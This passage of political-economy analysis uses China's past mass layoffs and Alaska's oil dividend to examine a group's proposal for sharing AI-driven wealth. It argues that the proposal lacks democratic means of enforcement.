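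China's earlier job losses suggest what might happen if displacement became widespread. State companies laid off nearly 30 million workers after 1998. The government set up re-employment centres that paid many of them a living allowance for up to three years, and it expanded income support for poor city residents. When tens of thousands protested over unpaid benefits in north-eastern cities in 2002, officials paid some of the money owed and jailed two of the organisers. People who could threaten unrest got transfers but no vote, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and better surveillance would weaken their threat.

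Pangoal's group recognises part of this danger, noting that governments usually expand welfare when the economy is growing and cut the broadest programmes first when money runs short. It proposes making citizens owners, so that a cut would offend everyone instead of a minority on benefits. Alaska's long-lived dividend partly supports this argument, although legislators have often reduced it.

But Alaskans can vote against those legislators. Chinese law already describes the large state companies as the property of the whole people, but citizens receive no dividend from them and do not choose who runs them. The group wants people whose lives AI has changed to rejoin "the process that decides their fate", but it does not propose elections, independent unions or courts that could enforce the dividend against the government.
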